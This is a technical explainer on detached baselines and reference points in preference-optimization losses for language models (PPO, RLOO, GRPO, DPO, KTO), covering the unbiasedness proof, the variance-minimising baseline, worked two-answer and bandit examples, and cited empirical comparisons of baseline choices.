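# What Detached Baselines and Reference Points Do in Preference Optimization Losses

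## What are baselines and reference points, and where do they appear in these losses?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. A judgement may be a grade from another model, a check that a maths answer is right, or a person's choice between two replies. The loss functions for this stage compare a score for each answer with a baseline or a reference point. A *baseline* is a number that the loss subtracts from an answer's reward. A *reference point* is a number that the loss subtracts inside a nonlinear function, usually from a log-probability or a difference of log-probabilities. The training software treats both as constants when it calculates how to change the model, even if the model itself produced them.

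Five common losses contain a baseline or reference point: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

### Policies, rewards and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning such a distribution over actions is a *policy*. Products of many small probabilities soon become too small for a computer to store, so software adds logarithms instead:

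$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the response, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training aims to raise the expected reward over responses that the policy itself samples, and it does so by gradient ascent, that is, by repeated small steps in the direction that raises the expectation fastest. Nobody can differentiate through the random choice of tokens, but the identity $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ gets around the difficulty:

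$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)\, s(x,y)], \qquad s(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The vector $s$ is the *score*, the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. The update is a sum of scores weighted by their rewards. A baseline $b$ changes the weights from $r$ to $r-b$, which is called the *advantage*. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the idea back to the name of REINFORCE, the algorithm these methods descend from. The name is an acronym in which "offset reinforcement" stands for the reward minus a baseline.

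Suppose a model answers one problem four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With $b=0$, the update pushes up the probability of the correct answer, and the three wrong ones contribute nothing to the update. With $b=0.25$, fixed in advance, the correct answer has weight 0.75 and each wrong one has weight −0.25. The two choices make any single update quite different, but they give the same gradient when averaged over many samples, because $b$ does not depend on the response it helps to weight.

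### The reference model and the two kinds of feedback

Most of these methods also keep a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

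The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the log-ratio inside this expectation from the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model was trained, where that model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Although PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, the penalty is not a baseline, because it varies with the response being judged and changes the training objective.

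These losses use different kinds of feedback. A *preference pair* holds a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. A *binary label* marks a response as good or bad on its own. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) list the losses side by side in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, assigning pairs to DPO and labels to KTO. PPO, RLOO and GRPO need a reward for each freshly sampled response, which often comes from a reward model trained on preference pairs.

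DPO and most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model to turn preference pairs into a differentiable loss. In this model, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where the *sigmoid* function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

### What it means to detach a number

Deep-learning software computes the gradient by recording each calculation that leads from the parameters to the loss, then working backward through that record. Detaching a quantity cuts the record at that point, so the loss still uses the quantity's value, but the gradient calculation treats it as a constant.

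```
logp      = log_prob(policy, prompt, response)  # depends on theta
advantage = detach(reward - baseline)           # from here on, a plain number
loss      = -advantage * logp
backward(loss)                                  # gradient = -advantage * score
```

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) shows this explicitly in its RLOO loss by applying a stop-gradient operator, which is another name for detaching, to the advantages.

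A detached baseline or reference point can still change during training. DPO's reference model is frozen, so the number it supplies for a given pair stays the same throughout. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in the objective behind DPO, only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the policy being trained, so the gradient flows only through that term. By contrast, a mean over sampled rewards changes with every batch. PPO's learned value function also changes, because a separate squared-error loss trains it to predict better, but the policy loss treats its predictions as constants. KTO's reference point depends directly on the current policy, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, chose to detach it to keep training stable.

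Unlike a constant added to the loss, a detached baseline or reference point affects the gradient, because it multiplies the score or appears inside a function that does. KTO's loss also has an added constant, the term $\lambda_y$, which keeps the loss above zero and could be deleted without affecting training.

### The five losses in one notation

In the table, $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ marks what the software detaches. $G$ is the number of responses sampled for one prompt, $\bar r$ is the average of their rewards, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is that average without response $i$. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the data. For a preference pair, the margin is $\Delta_\theta = \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the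 reference model. For a single response, the *implicit reward* is $h_\theta = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

| Method | Loss for one token, response or pair | The detached number | How the method computes it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $-\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)A_t)$, with $A_t = \mathrm{sg}(\hat R_t - V_t)$ | $V_t$, the predicted reward from token $t$ onward | A second network reads the partial response | Another model, often as large as the policy, and its training |
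| RLOO | $-A_i \log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, with $A_i = \mathrm{sg}(r_i - \bar r_{-i})$ | $\bar r_{-i}$, the leave-one-out mean | Average reward of the other $G-1$ responses | At least two sampled responses per prompt |
| GRPO | $-\min(\rho_t A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)A_i)$, with $A_i = \mathrm{sg}((r_i - \bar r)/\mathrm{std}(r))$ | $\bar r$, the group mean | Average reward of all $G$ responses | A group of sampled responses per prompt |
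| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \mathrm{sg}(\Delta_{\text{ref}})))$ | $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, the reference margin | The frozen model evaluates both responses | A frozen model, or its stored log-probabilities |
| KTO | Good: $\lambda_D[1-\sigma(\beta(h_\theta - \mathrm{sg}(z_0)))]$. Bad: $\lambda_U[1-\sigma(\beta(\mathrm{sg}(z_0) - h_\theta))]$ | $z_0$, an estimated KL divergence | Average log-ratio over mismatched prompts and responses | The frozen model and an extra forward pass |

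Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, years before it was used on chatbots. PPO clips $\rho_t$ to a range around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 in the paper's best setting) so that several updates on the same data cannot push the policy too far. The term $\hat R_t$ estimates the reward still to come. In the simplest version, it is the reward the response went on to earn, and $V_t$ is only a baseline. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, also mixes the value network's predictions at later tokens into $\hat R_t$, so the network helps estimate the reward as well as supplying the baseline.

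That network, the *critic*, takes the most memory of the items in the table. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, it is typically about the size of the policy. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that a model with seven billion parameters takes roughly 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. PPO keeps four such models (policy, critic, reference model, reward model), which together take about 56 gigabytes, not counting the working memory that training needs.

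RLOO and GRPO don't use a critic, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists as RLOO's advantage over PPO. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024), which brought RLOO to language-model training, treats the entire response as one action because the reward model grades only complete responses. Each response therefore has one baseline, instead of a separate one at every token as in PPO. The drawback is the time spent sampling, since *DeepSeekMath*, for example, drew 64 answers to each question.

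For the four earlier answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, RLOO gives the correct answer a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, and each wrong answer a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$, gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the estimate. GRPO's full loss also has a separate KL penalty, which the table omits; PPO and RLOO include theirs in the reward.

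DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that would maximise reward under a KL penalty and solve for the reward, which equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of that policy to the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels and the loss depends on the gap $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference model's log-probability is 3 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, the policy's must be more than 3 higher for the preferred response to have the higher implied reward.

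KTO's $z_0$ is in principle the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it properly would require sampling new text at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's response, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the original pairs because people often picked those responses for being notably good or bad, and their log-ratios are unusually large. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate is biased.

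They describe the rejected response as the reference point in DPO, since DPO judges the preferred response against it. But this reference point is not detached, because the gradient flows through the rejected response and pushes its probability down. The detached part of DPO's loss is $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$.

### Outside the sigmoid and inside it

An appendix to *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several methods as a coefficient times the score. For PPO the coefficient is the advantage. For GRPO it is the normalised advantage plus a small term from the KL penalty. For DPO it is a sigmoid. The five losses differ in this coefficient, the *gradient weight*.

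In PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the baseline acts linearly. Raising $b$ by 0.1 lowers every weight by 0.1, whatever the reward (GRPO then rescales the whole group by the same factor). This can change a weight's sign. A response with reward 0.6 has weight +0.05 against a baseline of 0.55, which encourages it, and −0.05 against a baseline of 0.65, which discourages it. PPO and GRPO also use a clip, which cancels the update for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction given by the sign of its advantage. The clip does nothing on the first step after sampling, when $\rho_t$ equals 1. On later steps, the baseline also influences which tokens the clip affects, because it helps determine that sign.

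DPO's gradient, for one pair, is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big).$$

The weight always lies between 0 and $\beta$, so the reference margin $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ can change the strength of a pair's update but not its direction, which the label alone decides. The size of this effect depends on $u = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$. At $u=0$, the sigmoid $\sigma(-u)$ equals 0.5, and a larger reference margin that lowers $u$ by 1 raises it to 0.73. At $u=4$, where the policy is already well ahead of the reference model, the same change raises it from 0.018 to 0.047. At $u=-4$, it barely rises, from 0.982 to 0.993.

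KTO's weight has yet another shape. Differentiating its loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda\beta\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,s(x,y), \qquad v = \beta(h_\theta - z_0),$$

with the minus sign and $\lambda_D$ for good responses, the plus sign and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. The product $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ peaks at 0.25 when the implicit reward equals $z_0$ and dies away on both sides, to about 0.018 at $v=\pm 4$. So $z_0$ selects which examples the training concentrates on. DPO, by contrast, keeps pulling at nearly full weight on a pair that the policy has badly wrong.

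### Presence and value as experiments

Researchers can ask whether the loss needs any one of these numbers at all (its *presence*) and, separately, whether it matters what the number equals (its *value*). They can use three manipulations to study these questions.

*Removing the number* means setting it to zero. For DPO, that leaves a loss on $\Delta_\theta$ alone. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two versions. One drops $z_0$, and the other drops the reference model and assumes it gives every response the same probability. A run labelled "no baseline" may well contain one, because the effect of a zero baseline depends on how the rewards are coded. A run with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline is the same as a run with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0.5 and twice the step size. Rafailov and colleagues also note that earlier projects normalised their reward models to an average of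 zero, which builds a baseline into the reward before the loss is computed.

*Shifting the baseline or reference point by a constant* keeps it in the loss but makes it wrong by a known amount. In RLOO, this means using $\bar r_{-i} + c$ for some chosen $c$. Other steps in the computation can accidentally cancel the shift and spoil the test. Many PPO implementations *whiten* the advantages by subtracting their batch average and dividing by their standard deviation, which removes a uniform shift completely. In DPO, adding the same amount to the reference log-probabilities of both responses leaves $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ unchanged, so the shift has to be applied to the margin instead. KTO handles one response at a time, so there is no second response to cancel the shift.

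*Replacing the number* means using a better or worse estimate of the same thing. An experimenter can replace a critic with a group mean, a group mean with a running average of all past rewards, or DPO's reference model with a stronger or weaker one. Comparing whole algorithms gives poor evidence about the baseline's effect because other things change too. Going from PPO to GRPO changes the baseline, but it also replaces token-level advantages with one per response, adds division by the standard deviation and moves the KL penalty. *OR Else* points out that the advantage estimator and the policy loss are separate design choices, so an experimenter can change the baseline and keep everything else the same.

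## Why can a baseline be subtracted without changing the average gradient?

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities add up to 1. Any parameter change that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount, so the scores (the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities) average to zero when weighted by probability. Subtracting a baseline subtracts a multiple of this average, which is also zero.

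### The proof

For a single prompt $x$ and a fixed $b$, the baseline contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[b\,s(x,y)] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

We first write the score as $\nabla\pi/\pi$, so the probability cancels. We can then move the gradient outside the sum because developers cap the length of responses, so there are only finitely many. It follows that $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)s] = \mathbb{E}[r s]$, the gradient of the expected reward.

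According to Weaver and Tao in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013, first presented in 2001), Ronald Williams had proved by 1988 that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. They also point out an error by Marbach and Tsitsiklis, who wrote in 1998 that any baseline other than the average reward adds a bias proportional to its distance from that average. The constant of proportionality is a sum of average scores, so it is zero and the baseline adds no bias.

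The proof does not require $b$ to be close to the rewards. A baseline of 1,000 for rewards between 0 and 1 still gives the right gradient on average, although any single update would be almost entirely noise.

### What independence requires

In practice, a baseline is rarely a fixed number. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that, given the prompt $x$, the baseline $b$ must be independent of the response $y$ whose score $s$ it multiplies. Then $\mathbb{E}[b\,s\mid x] = \mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid x] = 0$. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on earlier batches or on a coin toss. It may also depend on the other responses to the same prompt, since the policy samples those independently, so RLOO's leave-one-out mean is allowed.

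The condition also applies token by token. A baseline for token $t$ may depend on the prompt and every earlier token, but not on token $t$ itself, because the score of token $t$ averages to zero whatever came before it. This is why PPO's critic can supply a different baseline at each position.

A baseline that depends on the response being scored can change the average gradient. For example, setting $b=r$ gives every response an advantage of zero and erases the gradient. GRPO's group mean also depends on the response, since it includes that response's own reward. Han and Hu show that, before any division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and a slightly larger learning rate can compensate.

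Subtracting the group mean only rescales the average gradient if each reward depends on a single response. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) studies a reward with two parts, one for the answer itself and a penalty for agreeing with the other sampled answers. Each answer therefore affects the other answers' penalties as well as its own. Subtracting the group mean multiplies the average gradient of the first part by $(G-1)/G$ and that of the penalty by $(G-2)/G$. With four responses these factors are 0.75 and 0.5, so the penalty is too weak relative to the answer reward, and changing the learning rate cannot correct both. The paper's correction computes each baseline entirely from the other samples, which requires at least three responses per prompt.

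The proof also assumes that the current policy generated the responses. If another policy generated them, the average score is generally not zero, and subtracting a baseline can change what the training optimises.

### How the baseline changes the variance

The average gradient is what an infinite number of samples would give. Real updates use a few, and the baseline affects how far they stray from that average. Let the variance $V(b)$ be the expected squared distance between the gradient estimate from one response, $(r-b)s$, and the true gradient $g$. Since $g$ does not depend on $b$,

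$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2\big] - \|g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[r^2\|s\|^2] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}[r\|s\|^2] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2] - \|g\|^2.$$

This is a parabola in $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum,

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,\|s\|^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]},$$

and completing the square gives the cost of missing it:

$$V(b) = V(b^*) + (b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2].$$

The best baseline is thus the average reward, with each response weighted by its squared score norm $\|s\|^2$, which measures how strongly that response can move the parameters. Recent papers call this quantity the response's *energy*. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter similarly proved that the variance with a state-dependent baseline exceeds the optimal variance by a weighted squared distance from the optimal baseline (*Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*,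 2001).

The variance is a parabola symmetric about $b^*$, so a baseline too far from $b^*$ gives higher variance than no baseline. *VGAS* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models, points out that when $b^*$ is positive, a constant baseline reduces the variance only if it lies between 0 and $2b^*$. Two baselines equally far from $b^*$, such as $b^*-0.1$ and $b^*+0.1$, give the same variance, but training with them can lead to different results.

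Averaging $N$ independent estimates divides the variance by $N$, so a baseline that halves the variance helps a single update as much as sampling twice as many responses.

### Two answers, worked through

Suppose a policy can give only two answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the right answer, $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The score is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. The true gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at both $p=0.8$ and $p=0.2$.

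| Solve rate $p$ | Baseline | Estimate from a right answer | Estimate from a wrong answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 (mean reward) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.0576 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 ($b^*$) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1024 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 (mean reward) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0576 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 ($b^*$) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The gradient averages 0.16 in every row. In the second row, for example, $0.8\times0.04 + 0.2\times0.64 = 0.16$. But at $p=0.8$, using the mean reward as the baseline gives nine times the variance of using no baseline. The right answer is common but contributes very little, and most of the gradient comes from the wrong answer, which turns up one time in five and has a large score. At $p=0.2$, however, the mean reward cuts the variance by 44%.

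In general, $b^*=1-p$ here, so the best baseline falls as the mean reward rises. Weaver and Tao credit the two-answer formula to Peter Dayan, who found in 1990 that the best baseline weights each answer's reward by the probability of the *other* answer. The interval from *VGAS* implies that the mean reward is a better baseline than zero only when $p$ is below 2/3.

The variance is zero at $b^*$ only because the example has one parameter and two answers, so a single number can make both gradient estimates equal. With billions of parameters, the scores of different responses point in different directions, and no baseline can make the estimates equal.

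The example also slightly understates the value of the mean reward as a baseline, because a baseline of zero happens to suit rewards of 0 and 1. At $p=0.8$, adding 10 to both rewards leaves the true gradient at 0.16 but raises the variance without a baseline to about 16.6. With the mean reward, now 10.8, as the baseline, the variance stays at 0.0576. The mean shifts with any constant added to the rewards, which is useful when a reward model's scale has an arbitrary zero.

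### When is the mean reward the best choice?

Subtracting the mean reward from the formula for $b^*$ leaves

$$b^* - \mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\|s\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]}.$$

The expected reward is the variance-minimising baseline exactly when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared score norm. Papers often omit this condition. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the value function, the expected reward from the current point onward, as the variance-minimising baseline, but the two-answer example is a counterexample. *SocialRL* (2026) derives the value function only under an explicit assumption of independence from the score norm. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls the value function a heuristic "with seemingly little formal justification".

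Richard Sutton proposed the mean reward as a baseline in 1984, based on intuition and experiments rather than a proof. In 1992, Williams found "no basis for choosing" among baselines. Weaver and Tao later proved that the mean reward is optimal, but for a process that runs indefinitely, where each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it and the discounting of later rewards becomes negligible. In their three-state test system, the best constant baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to nearly the full average at 0.99. A language model that writes one answer and receives one grade is closer to the immediate-reward problem, which they treat separately. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the mean reward is optimal for that problem.

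For rewards of 0 and 1, if wrong answers have on average $k$ times the energy of right ones, then $b^* = p/(p+k(1-p))$, where $p$ is the solve rate. At a solve rate of 0.5, raising $k$ from 1 to 2 lowers $b^*$ from 0.5 to 0.33. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, noting that failed attempts are often longer and differ in entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens). A longer response sums more token scores, so its energy could well be higher.

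At $p=0.8$, the mean reward is worse than no baseline only when $k$ exceeds 6. In the two-answer example, $k$ is 16 because one answer is much rarer than the other. If energy grew in proportion to length, wrong answers would have to be more than six times as long as right ones for the mean reward to be worse than no baseline. For long text, the mean reward is therefore more likely to be a somewhat imperfect baseline than a harmful one.

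Whether energy grows with length is disputed. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) assume that it does. They treat the gradients of different tokens as roughly orthogonal, with norms from the same distribution, which makes $\|s\|^2$ proportional to the number of tokens. *VL Norm* (2025) offers some support. For 128 responses to one maths question, the squared distance of each response's gradient from the average grew roughly linearly with length, and other questions and layers showed the same pattern.

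Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found otherwise. Responses of the same length had widely varying energies, and among answers to the same prompt the longer ones tended to have less. They did not measure full gradients, though. They estimated each token's energy from the model's output probabilities as

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2,$$

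where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A token the model chose from two equally likely options gets 0.5. One it chose with 99% probability over a single alternative gets 0.0002, so 2,500 such tokens count as much as one even choice. By this measure a long answer full of routine steps can easily have less energy than a short, uncertain one. The formula is the exact squared norm of the gradient with respect to the model's final outputs, and extending it to all the parameters requires an assumption about how gradients spread through the network.

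### Optimal baselines in language-model training

Most training runs still use some form of average reward as the baseline. Computing $b^*$ exactly requires a separate gradient norm for every response, whereas software normally computes only the summed gradient. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites Greensmith and colleagues for the usual justification that the exact optimum takes a lot of computation and a baseline near the expected return captures most of the benefit.

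The alternative that takes the least compute weights rewards by length. Hao and colleagues' method, OPO, uses the baseline $\sum_i l_i r_i / \sum_i l_i$, where $l_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. They fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions, then trained it with either OPO or GRPO, sampling eight responses per question and drawing fresh samples for every update. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), OPO averaged 68.50% and GRPO 67.96%, a difference of fewer than three correct answers out of 480 (30 questions with 16 attempts each). On the 2025 exam, OPO averaged 50.00% and GRPO 50.21%, and on the MATH-500 problem set OPO led by 0.16 points. OPO had a larger lead in the chance of solving a 2025 problem at least once in 16 attempts, at 85.33% against 81.33%. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and OPO does not, so even these differences may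 not come from the baseline.

*LegalOne* (2026), a report on a family of models for legal reasoning, uses the same length-weighted average across a whole batch. Its stated reason is that the plain mean penalises long wrong answers too heavily. When wrong answers tend to be long, weighting by length lowers the baseline, which reduces that penalty.

Because these averages include the response's own reward, they shrink its advantage by its share of the total weight. With unequal weights, the shrinkage therefore differs between responses. A response that supplies half the tokens in its group loses half its advantage, while a short one loses very little.

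Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *OBLR-PO*, avoid this by leaving each response's own reward out of its baseline. They weight the other rewards by squared gradient norm, directly following the formula for $b^*$. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 60 steps, in batches of 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt. RLOO is the natural comparison because its baseline is the unweighted mean of the other rewards.

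| Model and method | OlympiadBench | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLOO | 22.6% | 87.7% | 3.7% | 67.8% | 42.5% |
| 4B, OBLR-PO | 24.1% | 88.6% | 7.4% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| 8B, RLOO | 24.7% | 89.0% | 11.1% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| 8B, OBLR-PO | 26.0% | 90.8% | 11.1% | 70.4% | 47.5% |

The large score differences are on small tests. Each AIME problem is worth 3.7 points, and the American Mathematics Competition (AMC) result favours OBLR-PO on the smaller model and RLOO on the larger. On the three bigger sets, OBLR-PO leads by up to 1.8 points, with one tie. But OBLR-PO also adjusts the learning rate at every step, based on an estimate of gradient noise. Without a run that changes only the baseline, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from $b^*$.

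The exact formula may require less extra computation than it appears to. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) avoids a second backward pass by using the fact that the gradient is linear in $b$. As the software processes a batch, it keeps one running total of the scores multiplied by their rewards and another of the scores alone. Once the score norms are known, it subtracts $b$ times the second total from the first. This method requires using the same $b$ for the whole batch.

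Li and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because it tested several baselines with the same training settings. The baseline they call the optimal global baseline is $b^*$ with energies estimated from output probabilities. Their own method, the optimal token baseline, computes a separate average at each position $t$, weighting each response by its accumulated energy up to that position. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with 16 responses per prompt and recorded each method's best score during training.

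| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (group mean) | 25.31 | 31.35 | 80.86 | 90.50 |
| RLOO (leave-one-out mean) | 24.38 | 28.96 | 74.53 | 90.56 |
| OPO (weighted by length) | 27.29 | 35.31 | 84.53 | 93.31 |
| Optimal global baseline | 30.10 | 33.13 | 80.55 | 90.75 |
| Optimal token baseline | 30.31 | 37.29 | 85.08 | 93.43 |

A closer approximation to $b^*$ did not reliably produce a better model. The optimal global baseline beat RLOO on all four tests in the first experiment, by nearly 6 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.2 on MATH-500. In a second experiment, where a Qwen2.5-7B model could run Python code between steps, the baseline's lead over RLOO was smaller, and it lost on MATH-500. It also did no better overall than OPO, losing on five of the eight tests across the two experiments, even though Li and colleagues argue that length, which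 OPO uses, is a poor stand-in for energy.

The token-level version scored highest on all eight, and by wide margins when the model could use code. In that setting it scored 41.46 on AIME 2024, against 25.00 for RLOO and 30.63 for the global baseline. Much of its lead seems to come from training remaining stable for longer. In the maths-only experiment, the other methods trained normally for a while and then collapsed as their gradient norms surged, so their best scores date from before the collapse. Training with the token baseline stayed stable. It also performed about as well with four responses per prompt as with 32, which cut the number of generated tokens by roughly two thirds.

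## Does the baseline's value matter if the average gradient stays the same?

The baseline's value still matters because training applies individual updates, not their average, and each update changes the policy that generates the next responses. After the same sample, two baselines with the same average gradient can push the policy in opposite directions, so the two runs then learn from different data. In some small problems, one baseline always leads to the best answer, while another sometimes leaves the policy permanently on a worse one.

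### Equal variance, different learning

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separated this effect from the baseline's effect on variance. The variance is a parabola in the baseline, centred on $b^*$, so the baselines $b^*+\varepsilon$ and $b^*-\varepsilon$ give the same variance. They also give the same average gradient. The usual convergence bounds for stochastic gradient methods depend on the average gradient, the variance and the curvature of the objective, so they predict the same progress with either baseline.

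The test problem was a *bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. This resembles training a language model on one prompt with a handful of possible answers. The bandit had three arms, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Each arm $a$ had its own parameter $\theta_a$, and the policy picked it with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. Training started from a bad policy, with about 88% of the probability on the worst arm, 12% on the middle one and 0.6% on the best.

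In 40 runs with $\varepsilon=-1/2$, many policies settled on a wrong arm, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline. With $\varepsilon=+1/2$, the policies reliably found the best arm. The expected reward also worked as a baseline, but learning was so slow that Chung and colleagues doubled the length of those runs.

The reason is the sign of $r-b$. With a baseline of 0.2, a sample of the middle arm has an advantage of +0.5, so the update makes that arm more likely and the policy samples it more often. With a baseline of 0.85, the same sample has an advantage of −0.15, and the update moves probability to the other arms. A low baseline therefore reinforces almost any arm the policy samples, which Chung and colleagues call *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes most sampled arms less likely, so the policy keeps trying the others. This can slow learning, but it makes an early run of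 bad luck easier to undo.

A high baseline also has drawbacks. When training started from equal probabilities, the minimum-variance and expected-reward baselines both performed very well. With $\varepsilon=+1/2$, every run still reached the best arm, but the policies' rewards fluctuated more. Some runs with $\varepsilon=-1/2$ failed even from this easier start.

### How a policy gets stuck

These experiments used the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter change affects the policy's probabilities. For this kind of policy, it adds $\alpha(r-b)/\pi(a)$ to the sampled arm's parameter, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\pi(a)$ is the arm's probability, and leaves the other parameters alone. The ordinary gradient adds $\alpha(r-b)(1-\pi(a))$ to the sampled arm's parameter and adjusts the others slightly. As an arm's probability approaches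 1, the factor $1-\pi(a)$ approaches zero, so the ordinary gradient's updates from sampling that arm shrink toward zero, while the natural gradient's do not.

The two-answer example from the previous section, with rewards of 1 and 0, shows how much this matters. Suppose the baseline is −1, the step size is 1 and both answers start at 50%. The wrong answer has an advantage of +1, so sampling it makes it more likely. The table gives the probability of the right answer after the wrong one is sampled several times in a row.

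| Wrong answers in a row | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.0014% | 9.4% |

Under the natural gradient, the right answer's probability falls so quickly that the policy has about a 41% chance of never sampling it, compared with zero under the ordinary gradient.

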